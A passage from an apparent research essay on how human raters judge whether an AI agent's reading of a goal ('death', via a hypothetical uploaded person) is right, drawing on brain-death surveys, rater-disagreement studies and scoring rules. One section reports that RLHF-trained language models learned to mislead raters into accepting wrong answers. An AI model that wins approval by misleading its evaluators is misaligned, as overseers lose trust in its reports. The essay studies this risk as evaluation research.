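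| The features behind the concept have come apart | Anna talks and remembers but has no body | No, if past use of "alive" favours neither answer |

All four can make raters disagree. The best evidence for telling them apart comes from the case of brain-dead patients on ventilators, because researchers have asked the public, students and doctors about it for decades.

### Facts that raters lack

Siminoff, Burant and Youngner (2004), in *Death and organ procurement*, telephoned 1,351 randomly selected adults in Ohio, described three hypothetical patients and asked whether each was dead. The table compares their answers with the three readings of death, again assuming that the brain-dead patient's memories are beyond recovery:

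| Patient | Heart reading | Brain reading | Information reading | Share who said "dead" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-dead | alive | dead | dead | 86.2% |
| In a coma | alive | alive | alive | 57.2% |
| In a persistent vegetative state | alive | alive | alive | 34.1% |

Many respondents knew little about brain death. Over 98% had heard the term, but only 33.7% believed a brain-dead person was legally dead. At least 52.5% must therefore have called the first patient dead without believing the patient was legally dead. According to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Many people still misunderstand "brain death" and its relation to organ donation*, 28% thought brain-dead patients can hear. Nearly 60% thought doctors stop the respirator before surgeons take the organs, when doctors actually stop it afterwards. The misunderstanding extends beyond Ohio. *Death pluralism* (2023)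 cites a review of 43 studies, with 18,603 participants, which found that people generally misunderstand the basic biology and legal status of brain death.

In *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, Ludka, Hurse and Brummett (2025) tried to correct mistakes like these by teaching people the facts before asking for their opinions. They showed 1,386 American adults a two-minute video and then gave them a five-question quiz. The average score was 88%. Participants then read about C.H., a brain-dead patient whose family insists that C.H. isn't dead until the heart stops. Of the participants, 81.1% correctly answered that C.H. was dead under current US law. But 41.9% thought that a hospital should have to continue treatment when a family rejects brain death, and 24.4% would want further treatment for themselves.

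The study had no comparison group that hadn't seen the video, so it can't show how much difference the video made. It does show that people who know the main facts can still disagree a great deal. Some of the 41.9% may have thought that C.H. was dead but that the hospital should respect the family anyway, so the figure can't be taken as the share who thought C.H. was alive.

Raters can't establish some facts because checking them takes more time or skill than they have, a familiar problem in evaluating AI systems. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a language model's answer was correct. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks but were better at convincing the raters. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about a long passage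 and by 18.3 points on programming problems.

The questions in this experiment had correct answers, and someone could have found many of them in an afternoon. But the raters' errors did not stay random, because training had rewarded the models for winning approval. An agent that writes its own reports on scanned people could also learn to win raters' approval this way if its developers train it on their verdicts.

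### Answering an easier question

The Ohio figure for coma is hard to explain. Most respondents called the comatose patient dead, although some people wake from comas and all three readings count such a patient as alive. The list might be missing a reading, but the obvious addition, "a person has died when they will never be conscious again", seems to fit a lasting vegetative state at least as well, and only about a third of respondents called that patient dead.

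People may instead have answered a different question, such as whether the patient had any hope or whether only a machine was keeping them going. People who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing, which Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called attribute substitution in 2002. If American law gives the right answer, 57% of the Ohio respondents were wrong about the coma patient. Because that is more than half, telephoning many more people would have strengthened support for the wrong answer.

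People can mistake one case for another even when the description rules it out. Tan, Cruse and colleagues (2026), in *Willing to Donate?*, asked 505 people in the UK to imagine that two senior doctors had found a relative to be brain-dead. The text stated that the relative had died. Several participants still confused brain death with a vegetative state, and one preferred donating organs to keeping loved ones "alive but in a vegetative state".

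An answer that seems to swap one question for another can also turn out to be reasonable. Skowronski, Ramnani and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of the perceptions of death*, describe a Canadian survey of 189 people at a public festival. When a patient had asked doctors not to attempt resuscitation, 68% thought the patient was dead after five minutes without circulation, compared with 53% when the patient had made no such request. The bodies were in the same condition, so some people seem to have answered "Should the doctors still try?" instead of "Is the patient dead?"

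But a definition proposed in the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Review of Human Tissue Laws* (2025) would draw a similar distinction. It says a person dies when the critical functions of the brain have permanently ceased. "Permanently" means those functions cannot resume on their own and nobody will restore them, perhaps because doing so would violate the patient's valid end-of-life decision. On this definition, a request not to attempt resuscitation can affect when someone dies. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that raters have answered a different question merely because their verdicts depend on something that seems irrelevant.

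Asking both questions is more informative. *Death, dying and donation* (Skowronski, O'Leary and colleagues, 2020) described a brain-dead patient to 1,017 Australian adults. Of these, 70.2% agreed that the patient was dead and 75.7% favoured removing life support. Of the 303 who did not agree, 136 still favoured removing it. At least these 136 people treated "Is the patient dead?" and "Should treatment stop?" as separate questions. For Anna, an evaluator could ask both whether she sounds like herself and whether she is alive, and see whether anyone answers the two differently.

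### Judgment without feedback

Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how firefighters and nurses make decisions, had long disagreed about whether to trust expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that reliable intuition requires an environment with regular cues to what will happen, and enough practice and feedback to learn those cues. Firefighters and chess players usually have both, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters usually do not. How confident someone feels is a poor guide to whether they meet these requirements.

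Kahneman and Klein also pointed out that a professional can be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others. A doctor who predicts that a patient will never wake may later find out that the prediction was wrong, but if the doctor judges that a patient who will never wake is dead, nothing that happens to the patient afterwards will show whether that judgment was right. Experience in intensive care should therefore improve doctors' prognoses much more than their judgment of what counts as death.

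The surveys fit this expectation. Skowronski and colleagues reviewed 45 surveys and found that, in most of the studies that asked, about 75% of respondents accepted brain death as the death of the person, although most of those studies questioned health workers. That is close to the Australian public's 70.2% and below the 86.2% in Ohio. Responses also varied widely. In a survey in Qatar, 46.8% of physicians and 18.2% of nurses considered brain death equivalent to death. In a 1999 American survey, 62% of medical staff agreed that losing the higher brain alone is death, although US law requires the loss of all brain functions.

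Medical training may help a little. *The impact of clinical education on knowledge and attitudes towards brain death* (2023) compared 94 Polish medical students who had not begun clinical training with 75 who had. In the first group, 37.2% agreed that brain death was equivalent to cardiopulmonary death, as did 50.7% of the second. The samples were small, and a difference of this size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.196).

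Philosophers have even less feedback, though some have thought about strange cases for years. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a 2020 survey to which they invited 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 completed it. One question concerned a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere out of new matter. Another concerned mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain, much as in Anna's case. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these answers:

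| Question | Survival | Death | Other | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 25.5% | 1,575 |
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.8% | 1,016 |

Some people accepted more than one answer, so the rows add up to slightly more than 100%. The figures exclude anyone who skipped the question or felt too unfamiliar with it.

People's general theories don't settle their verdicts on these cases. In the same survey, 43.7% favoured a psychological view of personal identity, the family of views behind the information reading, and only 19.1% favoured a biological one. Yet more than half said that uploading is death. These answers can be consistent, since someone can think that memories and character make a person who they are but doubt that a computer could be conscious or that a copy continues the original. But an evaluator who asked only about principles would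 have predicted the verdicts poorly.

Building a teletransporter would not provide the missing feedback, because a mere copy of the traveller would also step out and say "I survived". Bourget and Chalmers value their survey as a record of what philosophers think, but they don't claim that it is a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

### When past use favours neither answer

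The Polish students disagreed about brain death even though nearly all of them knew that it was irreversible (96.8% of those without clinical training and all of those with it). Brain-dead patients have no consciousness and cannot breathe on their own, but they have a heartbeat and warm skin, and with support their bodies can heal wounds. Before ventilators, people saw these signs of life and death together only briefly, so they never had to decide whether "dead" applied to someone who had both.

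The Australian Law Reform Commission describes the view that brain-dead patients fit neither the traditional concept of life nor that of death, so someone has to decide which concept to expand. If that is right, "dead" has open texture in these cases, and even a rater who knows everything about the patient has no existing answer to report. The same may be true of Anna. If so, teaching raters about processors would correct their mistakes about processors but wouldn't resolve their disagreement about her.

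Researchers often assume that people who doubt brain death don't understand it. Skowronski and colleagues criticise studies that treat every doubt as a gap in knowledge, since some people reject brain death because of their values. In *Attitudes toward organ donation among university students in the United Arab Emirates* (2025), 83.7% of respondents had heard of brain death but only 42.8% accepted it as death. The main reason for rejecting it was that the heart still beats, which is true. Some respondents may have thought that a beating heart meant a chance of recovery, which a short lesson could correct, but others may have meant that someone with a beating heart is alive.

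An evaluator can separate the two groups by teaching raters the facts and asking again. Any disagreement that disappears came from ignorance. The rest is harder to interpret, because the case may be open, the raters may have different values, or they may all lack the practice needed to find an answer. The evaluator can't tell which from the verdicts alone, but asking raters for their reasons may give some clues.

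### How strange should the cases be?

If judgment gets worse as cases become stranger, an evaluator might want to use only ordinary ones. But ordinary cases rarely separate the readings. To see how the two effects combine, let d be the share of some kind of case on which two readings differ, and suppose that one reading is right about all of these cases. The gap Δ in the bound derived earlier then equals d. With two readings and a 5% risk of a wrong choice, the number of verdicts is

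m = 8.76 / ((1 − 2η)²d²)

Here η is again the chance that a verdict is wrong. The values of d and η in this table are made up to illustrate the trade-off:

| Kind of case | d | η | d(1 − 2η) | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.019 | about 24,800 |
| Moderately new | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.21 | about 199 |
| Very strange | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.054 | about 3,006 |

Familiar cases require many verdicts because 98 of every 100 verdicts don't separate the readings. Very strange cases nearly always separate them, but each verdict is little more reliable than a coin toss. Moderately new cases need the fewest verdicts because they have the largest value of d(1 − 2η).

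Moderately new cases are best only if d(1 − 2η) rises and then falls as cases become stranger. It starts near zero because candidate readings, by definition, agree on familiar cases. The later fall is much less certain, because it requires η to get close enough to one half. With d = 0.9, very strange cases need fewer verdicts than moderately new ones whenever η is below about 0.38. At η = 0.2, they would need only 31.

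The philosophers' answers fall on both sides of that threshold. Among those who chose only survival or only death, 47% chose survival for the teletransporter and 33% chose it for uploading. If the majority is right, these shares are the values of η, so teletransporter cases would be worse than the moderately new ones and uploading cases would be better. (If the majority is wrong, η is above one half for both.) Uploading is arguably stranger, since it replaces the person's matter with a different kind, yet it divided philosophers less. In Ohio, most people were probably more familiar with comas than with brain death, but they judged comas much less accurately by the standard of American law. So η doesn't always rise with strangeness, and an evaluator shouldn't assume that a moderately new case is a good one without testing it on some raters.

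The calculation also assumes that the evaluator draws cases at random within each kind. If a program can work out what each reading implies about every case, the evaluator can discard the cases on which the readings agree. The number of verdicts then depends only on η:

- familiar: 10
- moderately new: 18
- very strange: 2,435

Now the familiar cases are best, provided that raters judge the few separating ones as well as they judge the rest.

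That is unlikely for many pairs of readings. Raters could misjudge all of the 2% of familiar cases that separate two readings and still have an overall error rate of 3%. In an ordinary hospital, the cases that separate the heart and brain readings include brain-dead patients, about whom people disagree far more than they do about ordinary corpses. But the easy surgical patients also separate these two readings, so strange cases aren't needed to tell them apart.

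A milder case than Anna's for comparing the brain and information readings might be a patient whose brain stopped permanently an hour ago but whose memories a future machine could still read. Only the machine is unfamiliar. The patient is dead under the brain reading and alive under the information reading. An evaluator could try this case on a small panel first, although the size of the minority would give only a lower bound on η. If 15% of the panel dissented, η would be 0.15 with the majority right and 0.85 with the majority wrong.

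Another problem with the figure of 0.47 is that η makes sense only where a right answer exists. Suppose that about 91% of the very strange cases have no right answer and raters split evenly on them, while on the remaining 9% raters miss the right answer 15% of the time. The scores would behave as if η were 0.91 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.15, or about 0.47. The evaluator would still need around 3,000 verdicts, and would then choose a reading based on the 9%, even though most of what the agent met in such cases had no settled answer. Better information could lower η if raters were making mistakes in 47% of cases, but it could do very little when most of the cases have no right answer.

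### What the law did about brain death

Optimists about human judgment can point out that we often extend concepts to strange cases. Franklin and colleagues note that a significant part of parliaments' legal work is clarifying concepts when new situations arise. Brain death looks like one such success. In the 1950s, doctors described a coma from which nobody returned. By 1981, the United States had a model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, that counted the irreversible loss of all brain functions as death, and every state has since adopted some version of this standard. Most people in the surveys above agree that a brain-dead patient is dead. If ordinary people and courts could extend the concept of death to these patients, perhaps raters can also judge Anna's case.

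How much this supports a test with raters depends on whether lawmakers were recognising that brain-dead patients were dead or agreeing to treat them as dead.

In *Debates about Death Definitions*, Stewart, Skowronski and colleagues (2025) argue that the legal recognition of brain death was a decision made to protect organ donation, and would not have happened without that need. Surgeons needed organs from patients whose hearts were still beating, and they needed to know that taking them was not a crime. Stewart and colleagues add that lawyers have often defined death to suit a practical aim. English common law once treated monks as dead so that their property could pass to their heirs. When two joint owners die together, a court may presume that the elder died first, which is understood as a legal rule and not a medical finding.

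The history of the original justification for the brain-death standard also suggests that lawmakers made a decision. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission, the main argument for many years was that the brain integrates the body's functions, so a body without a working brain is only a collection of living parts. Doctors then learned that brain-dead bodies can fight infection and maintain their temperature with support. Stewart and colleagues describe a girl who went through puberty after a diagnosis of brain death, and a review that found 24 cases of doctors supporting brain-dead pregnant women. If lawmakers had been reporting a judgment about integration, these findings should have led them to withdraw it. They kept the standard, and its defenders looked for other reasons. The President's Council on Bioethics in the United States proposed consciousness and the ability to breathe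 independently as the criteria that matter, and critics replied that singling out breathing was arbitrary.

This is good evidence but not decisive, because people can judge correctly before they can explain why. Perhaps doctors in the 1960s saw that someone who had permanently lost consciousness was dead, then defended that judgment with the wrong theory. The Ohio survey gives this some support, since most respondents called the brain-dead patient dead without believing the patient was legally dead. But if respondents were judging by loss of consciousness, they should have said much the same about the vegetative patient, and two thirds did not. The students in *Polish Nursing and Midwifery Master's Students' Perceptions of Ethical and Legal Dilemmas* (2025) also distinguished the two conditions, as 82.5% accepted the medical definition of brain death and 87.4% refused to equate vegetative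 states with death.

The law also varies in ways that would be strange if lawmakers were recording a fact. In New Jersey, a person with a religious objection can opt out of brain death, and doctors must then wait for the heart to stop. Two patients in the same condition can thus differ in legal status because they live in different states. Ludka and colleagues report that a committee began considering revisions to the American model law in 2021, including a wider right to opt out, but paused in 2023 because its members could not reach a consensus. Australian law requires the loss of all brain function, although doctors' guidelines generally allow some hormonal activity to continue. The Australian Law Reform Commission has proposed requiring only the loss of critical functions, which would bring the law closer to practice. Its final report was due by 25 September 2026.

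The history looks more like an agreed decision than an accurate reading of what "dead" already meant. Judgment did limit the options, since a definition that counted heart-surgery patients as dead would have had no chance of being adopted. Within those limits, legislators chose an answer that served a purpose and most people could accept. They had the authority to choose and could revise the choice when its justification failed. Raters who spend a minute on Anna have no such authority unless someone gives it to them. If they split 60 to 40, the evaluator can't cite the success of the brain-death definition as a reason to think the majority is right.

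## Scoring when raters disagree

A 60–40 split over Anna could mean that most raters were guessing, or that two groups firmly disagree. The agreement score is the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs to find out why the raters disagreed before deciding how to score the split.

### Why raters disagree

People who label text for machine learning have faced this problem for years. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) traced disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context, and argued against simply trying to minimise it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) has a similar list and separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation. For a transferred goal, it is useful to distinguish five causes:

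| Cause | What a rater might say about Anna | Same answer when asked again? | Chooses "undecided"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | nothing, or something that doesn't fit the case | about half the time | no more than any other button |
| A different understanding of the case | "It only plays back recordings of her" | nearly always | rarely |
| A different reading of the goal | "Her body died, and that's what death means" | nearly always | rarely |
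| Different values | "Call it what you like, we owe nothing to a computer" | nearly always | rarely |
| Indecision | "She remembers everything, but I can't call that living" | often not | often |

Asking raters the same question again separates carelessness and indecision from the other three causes of disagreement. An "undecided" option then helps to tell careless raters from undecided ones, and raters' stated reasons help to tell the other three causes apart. To distinguish different readings of the goal from different values, the evaluator can define "death" and ask whether the agent should have prevented it. Raters who differed only over the word's meaning should then agree.

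*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared pairs of chatbot answers. The raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why. They found errors in the chatbots' answers in only 14% and 24% of the divided pairs, while different tastes in length were a factor in 38% and 44%. In about a fifth, the request was ambiguous. For example, someone had told a chatbot to pretend to be a database server, and one answer described the server while the other started acting as one.

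Three of the researchers also classified the same examples separately to see whether they agreed on the causes. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were inferring the causes from the answers, so asking raters directly should work better, although people sometimes invent a reason after answering.

### Asking the same question again

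Suppose half the raters call Anna alive, and the evaluator asks them all again a week later. If everyone is guessing, each rater has a 50% chance of repeating the first answer, but if the raters are split between two firmly held opinions, nearly all of them will repeat it.

A careless rater who always presses the left-hand button will look perfectly consistent, so the evaluator should swap the buttons between sessions. The description should stay the same, since new wording can also change verdicts.

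A repeat rate between 50% and 100% is ambiguous. If 80% of raters repeat their answer, 40% may be guessing while the rest are firm, or everyone may have a usual answer and depart from it about 11% of the time. The evaluator has to ask each person more than twice to distinguish these cases.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed answers from 52 people, who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the patients' sides switched and their details reordered so that people were less likely to notice the repetition.

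On three easy pairs, over 99% of answers favoured the same patient, and people gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time. On three contested pairs, people gave their own most common answer 86% to 88% of the time. The averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report imply that a person had roughly an 80% chance of giving the same answer to a contested pair on any two occasions. Answers to the most evenly divided pair split 53 to 47. Most of that split must have come from lasting differences between people, since guessing would have produced only about 50% agreement on retest. But 47 of the 52 people changed their answer on at least one of the six pairs.

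The changes in people's answers seem to reflect the difficulty of the choice more than carelessness. People had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the most evenly divided pair, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for other answers. People were also less consistent when their own apparent priorities favored the two patients about equally.

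An evaluator can use retest results to correct the original split. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define a rater's primary label as the answer that person would give most often if asked many times. Let f be the chance that a rater departs from it on any one occasion. A rater who answers twice contradicts themselves if they depart from it exactly once, so the share who change their answer is

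r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If a share p of the answers are "alive", the share of people whose usual answer is "alive" is

p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

For a 60–40 split, this gives:

| Raters who change their answer, r | Chance of departing from the usual answer, f | Share whose usual answer is "alive", p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60% |
| 18% | 0.1 | 62.5% |
| 32% | 0.2 | 66.7% |
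| 42% | 0.3 | 75% |
| 48% | 0.4 | 100% |

In the last row, every rater leans towards "alive" but says "dead" 40% of the time, so an unstable split can come from raters who all lean the same way.

The formula assumes that all raters are equally likely to change their answer on a given case. Suppose that 80% of them guess at random and 20% always say "alive". Then 60% of the answers are "alive", and 40% of raters change their answer on retest. The formula would give an estimate of 72% of people leaning towards "alive", but only the 20% who always say "alive" lean either way. I would trust the formula more if each rater had answered several times.

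### Letting raters say they are undecided

A yes-or-no question forces undecided people to choose, and they may not choose at random. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they do, using 15 questions about which patient should receive a kidney. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient, while another group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin.

| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
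|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | not offered |
| Could flip a coin | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

If undecided people chose at random, splitting the 275 coin flips evenly should reproduce the first group's result. An even split gives the popular patient 77%, which is lower than the first group's result by a statistically significant margin. Leaving out the coin flips gives 89%, which is too high. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin chose the popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose, so they had a leaning even though they were undecided.

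An evaluator can record both a rater's indecision and their leaning by first offering "undecided" as an option, then asking those who pick it which answer they would choose if they had to. Offering more than one kind of "undecided" would also help. McElfresh and colleagues list several reasons for indecision: the options may seem equally good, both may be unacceptable, or each may be better in some respect. For Anna, the evaluator could offer "I need to know more", "I can't decide" and "neither word fits". The last answer would suggest that the concept doesn't cover her case.

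In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked AI models from several companies, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, who should get a kidney, with flipping a coin as one option. The models almost never chose the coin flip, whereas people did so across most of the questions. Replacing the coin flip with options such as "I need more information" made little difference. These models are now old, so the rates may be out of date.

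The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. The models started to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. A candidate reading could likewise leave the right number of cases undecided but pick the wrong cases, so the evaluator has to compare the reading's undecided answers with people's case by case.

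### When does a majority help?

If the evaluator still wants one answer per case, the usual method is to take a vote. Suppose a case has a right answer and each of 11 raters independently has a 60% chance of giving it. The majority is right if at least six of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11, or about 0.75

With 101 such raters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each rater is right only 50% of the time, so is the majority, whatever the size of the panel. Below 50%, as with the raters swayed by the scan's voice, the majority is right less often than a single rater. Voting is most useful against carelessness, where errors are independent and most people still get the answer right. It doesn't help when the panel is undecided, and when people have different values it shows only which side is larger.

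Small panels may not even identify the majority view reliably. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built the ChaosNLI dataset by collecting 100 answers to each of 4,645 questions about short texts. For one question, raters read a description of a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones and judged whether it followed that she was listening to music. Three of the five original raters said it did, but 93 of the 100 new raters said the description left the matter open.

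For much of the dataset, Nie and colleagues chose questions on which only three of the original five raters had agreed. On these questions, the new majority differed from the old one 25% of the time in one collection and 32% in another, which is roughly what one should expect when opinion is close. If 55% of a population would call Anna alive, the majority of a random panel of five has only a 59% chance of agreeing with the majority of the population.

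Careful raters might disagree, so Nie and colleagues couldn't use agreement to check the quality of the raters' work. Instead, they added questions that nearly everyone answers the same way and blocked raters who got too many of them wrong. An evaluator could do the same with questions about ordinary corpses and patients in surgery. This would help identify inattentive raters, but it wouldn't show which raters were right about Anna.

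### The agreement ceiling

Even with careful raters, disagreement limits how high a reading can score. Take 100 cases. On 60 of them, 95% of raters give the same answer, and on the other 40, only 55% do. A reading that gives the majority's answer every time has an expected agreement score of

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.79

No reading that answers yes or no can do better, so 0.79 is the agreement ceiling. Now take a reading that gives the minority's answer on all 40 contested cases:

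0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.75

The two readings disagree about every contested case, but their overall scores differ by only 0.04. In the test of a transferred goal, the contested cases are likely to be the strange ones that separate the remaining readings, so the overall score barely shows the difference the evaluator wanted to find. By the bound derived earlier, telling the two readings apart takes about 5,500 verdicts drawn from all the cases, compared with 877 from the contested ones. The evaluator should therefore report the scores on the contested cases, 0.55 and 0.45, separately.

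Comparing readings with individual people doesn't solve this. Two randomly chosen raters agree on a clear case with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and on a contested one with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. Over all 100 cases, they agree 74.5% of the time. The reading that reverses every contested case matches a rater's judgments slightly more often than two raters match each other, so it would pass a test that required only human-level agreement.

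A reading that gives the majority answer can score higher than the raters' agreement with each other, as in the earlier example of ten raters, though researchers often treat that agreement as the ceiling. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two noisy raters and a model trained on their answers. The raters' agreement with each other was 0.58 on F1, a common accuracy measure, and the model's agreement with them was 0.67. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) found a similar pattern with four real people who scored 168 images. Pairs of them gave the same score 57.6% of the time on average, while an automatic judge matched their majority 67.9% of the time.

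In real data, the highest possible score can be low. In one set of kidney questions that Dickerson and colleagues used, 17.31% of people's answers went against the majority, so no reading that always picked a patient could have matched more than 82.69% of them. Gordon and colleagues calculated a ceiling for software that detects toxic comments, using ROC AUC, the chance that the software ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. Published systems had reached 0.95 against majority labels, and the task looked nearly solved because those labels left out everyone who disagreed. Software that predicted every majority label perfectly would score only 0.73 against individual people's primary labels.

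### Other ways to keep score

The scoring rules treat the two readings in the example quite differently:

| Scoring rule | Follows every majority | Reverses the 40 contested cases |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the majority label | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average agreement with individual raters | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Average agreement, contested cases only | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Squared distance from the share of raters (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.123 |

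Majority labels give the largest gap between the readings, but only because a 55–45 split counts the same as a unanimous vote. If nearly all the raters were guessing on those 40 cases, the gap of 0.40 would be almost meaningless.

Chance-corrected measures describe the raters themselves. The most flexible is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement. If every case has the same number of verdicts, it is the share of pairs of verdicts on the same case that differ. D_e is the share that would differ among pairs drawn at random from the whole dataset, regardless of case. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It allows for missing verdicts, which is useful when each rater sees only some of the cases, and for scales on which some disagreements are larger than others.

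In the example, D_o is 1 − 0.745 = 0.255. If the majority says "dead" in half the clear cases and half the contested ones, D_e is 0.5 and alpha is 0.49. If the majority says "dead" in every case, 79% of all verdicts are "dead", D_e falls to 2 × 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.33, and alpha falls to 0.23. The raters agree as often as before, but chance would now produce more of that agreement. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing the same effect in Cohen's kappa, a related measure for two raters. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) warns against universal cut-offs for "good" and "poor" agreement, partly because strongly negative values may be impossible with more than two raters. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends giving confidence intervals and analysing the pattern of disagreement. For a transferred goal, the pattern is probably more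 useful than alpha, since alpha can't show which reading is better.

Another approach is to score a reading against the full distribution of answers. The reading predicts the share q of raters who will say "dead", and the evaluator compares q with the actual share p, for example by averaging (q − p)² over the cases. A plain yes or no counts as a prediction of 1 or 0, which gives the figures in the last row of the table. A reading that gave the majority's answer on the clear cases but predicted an even split on the contested ones would have an error of only 0.0025, so this method rewards correctly predicting where raters will disagree.

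Nie and colleagues recommended this kind of scoring after finding that the language models of 2020 matched the majority about 90% of the time on the clearest questions but only about half the time on the questions that divided raters most. They also had a second panel of 100 people answer some of the questions. On one collection, the second panel's answers were about 0.06 from the first panel's on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best model's predictions were 0.22 away. Researchers still use the approach. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses ChaosNLI to align language models on ambiguous questions. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (Cui, Huang and Abeynayake, 2026) scores models by their distance from annotators' answers on four sets of texts, including abusive messages and posts about Brexit.

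Gordon and colleagues object that software usually has to make one decision. A model could predict perfectly that 45% of people will find a comment harmless, but the website still has to keep or delete it, and many people will dislike the result either way. An agent that has to decide whether to switch off Anna's computer faces the same problem. A reading also scores well for reproducing the split, whatever caused it. If 45% of raters thought that Anna's program only played recordings, a reading that predicts the 45% has learned their mistake.

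An agent that knows a case is contested can still wait or ask. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score an AI system's answers, scored one answer above the other by about as much when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Models that predicted a range of scores distinguished the two cases better. Zhang and colleagues also found that automated judges penalised chatbots for asking what the user meant by an ambiguous request. Scoring readings this way would train an agent not to ask about Anna.

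Scoring each group of raters separately can reveal differences that an average hides. Suppose 80 of 100 raters judge ventilator patients by the brain reading, while the other 20 have a religious objection and judge by the heart reading. The brain reading then scores 0.8 overall, but 1 in the larger group and 0 in the smaller one. If the 20% of dissenting answers instead came from careless raters spread evenly across both groups, the brain reading would score about 0.8 in each. Small groups need extra recruits because a score based on ten verdicts has a standard error of up to 0.16. An evaluator who compares enough small groups will also find some differences by chance.

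### Whose verdicts should count?

All of these scores depend on who the raters are. On the settling view, they should be the people with authority over the goal, or a fair sample of those the agent will affect. On the reporting view, they should be people who know what the goal's words meant and can understand the case. A cheap online panel may not meet either requirement. Dickerson and colleagues caution that their human data come mainly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that other cultures may have different moral priorities and different norms about indecision.

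Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that developers discard disagreement too readily, even on questions with a factual answer. In one of their examples, a single evaluator notices that an AI system's output threatens someone's privacy, because only she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it. A majority vote would treat her as an outlier, but if she gave her reason, the other evaluators could check it.

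Fazelpour and Fleisher also argue that adding raters from the right demographic groups is not enough. They draw on standpoint theory, which holds that people can gain special knowledge of a form of oppression by reflecting on it and resisting it together. Members of the affected group are more likely to have this knowledge, but not all of them do, and outsiders can acquire it. They therefore suggest working with community leaders and advocacy groups. For questions about death, an evaluator might look for people who have had to think about a hard case, such as intensive-care nurses and the families of brain-dead patients. These people may be better informed but not representative, so it would be wise to recruit a general sample as well and report the two separately.

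There is still a good case for aggregating verdicts. Voting removes independent mistakes, and a single score lets an evaluator compare readings by a rule fixed in advance. Without such a rule, someone who favours the information reading could always find a minority that supports it. Fazelpour and Fleisher themselves accept that not every minority view deserves to be preserved. But from a majority label alone, an evaluator can't tell which raters misunderstood the case and which had different values, or see that confidence should be lower.

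The two approaches conflict over whether raters should talk to each other. Fazelpour and Fleisher think much of the value of disagreement comes from discussion, in which people have to give evidence and scrutinise the other side's. But the voting calculation requires independent verdicts, and raters who have talked may all repeat one persuasive person's mistake. The evaluator can get both independent verdicts and the benefits of discussion by first collecting verdicts and reasons privately, then letting the raters discuss the case and asking them again.

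The evaluator can also wait to aggregate until someone has to make a decision. If the evaluator keeps each rater's verdicts and reasons, and later learns that a third of the panel thought Anna's program only played recordings, the evaluator can tell those raters how it works and ask them again. An evaluator who kept only "alive, 60%" would have to ask the whole panel again.

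## Helping raters judge cases beyond their understanding

An evaluator can tell raters in one sentence that Anna's program does more than play recordings. Other facts about her may be much harder to explain, because the agent's world model may describe her in terms no person has used before. To help, the evaluator could give raters more time, let them talk to one another, bring in subject experts, provide an AI assistant, or teach them some of the new model's concepts. These options are listed roughly in order of how much they change the rater, from least to most.

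### Time, discussion and experts

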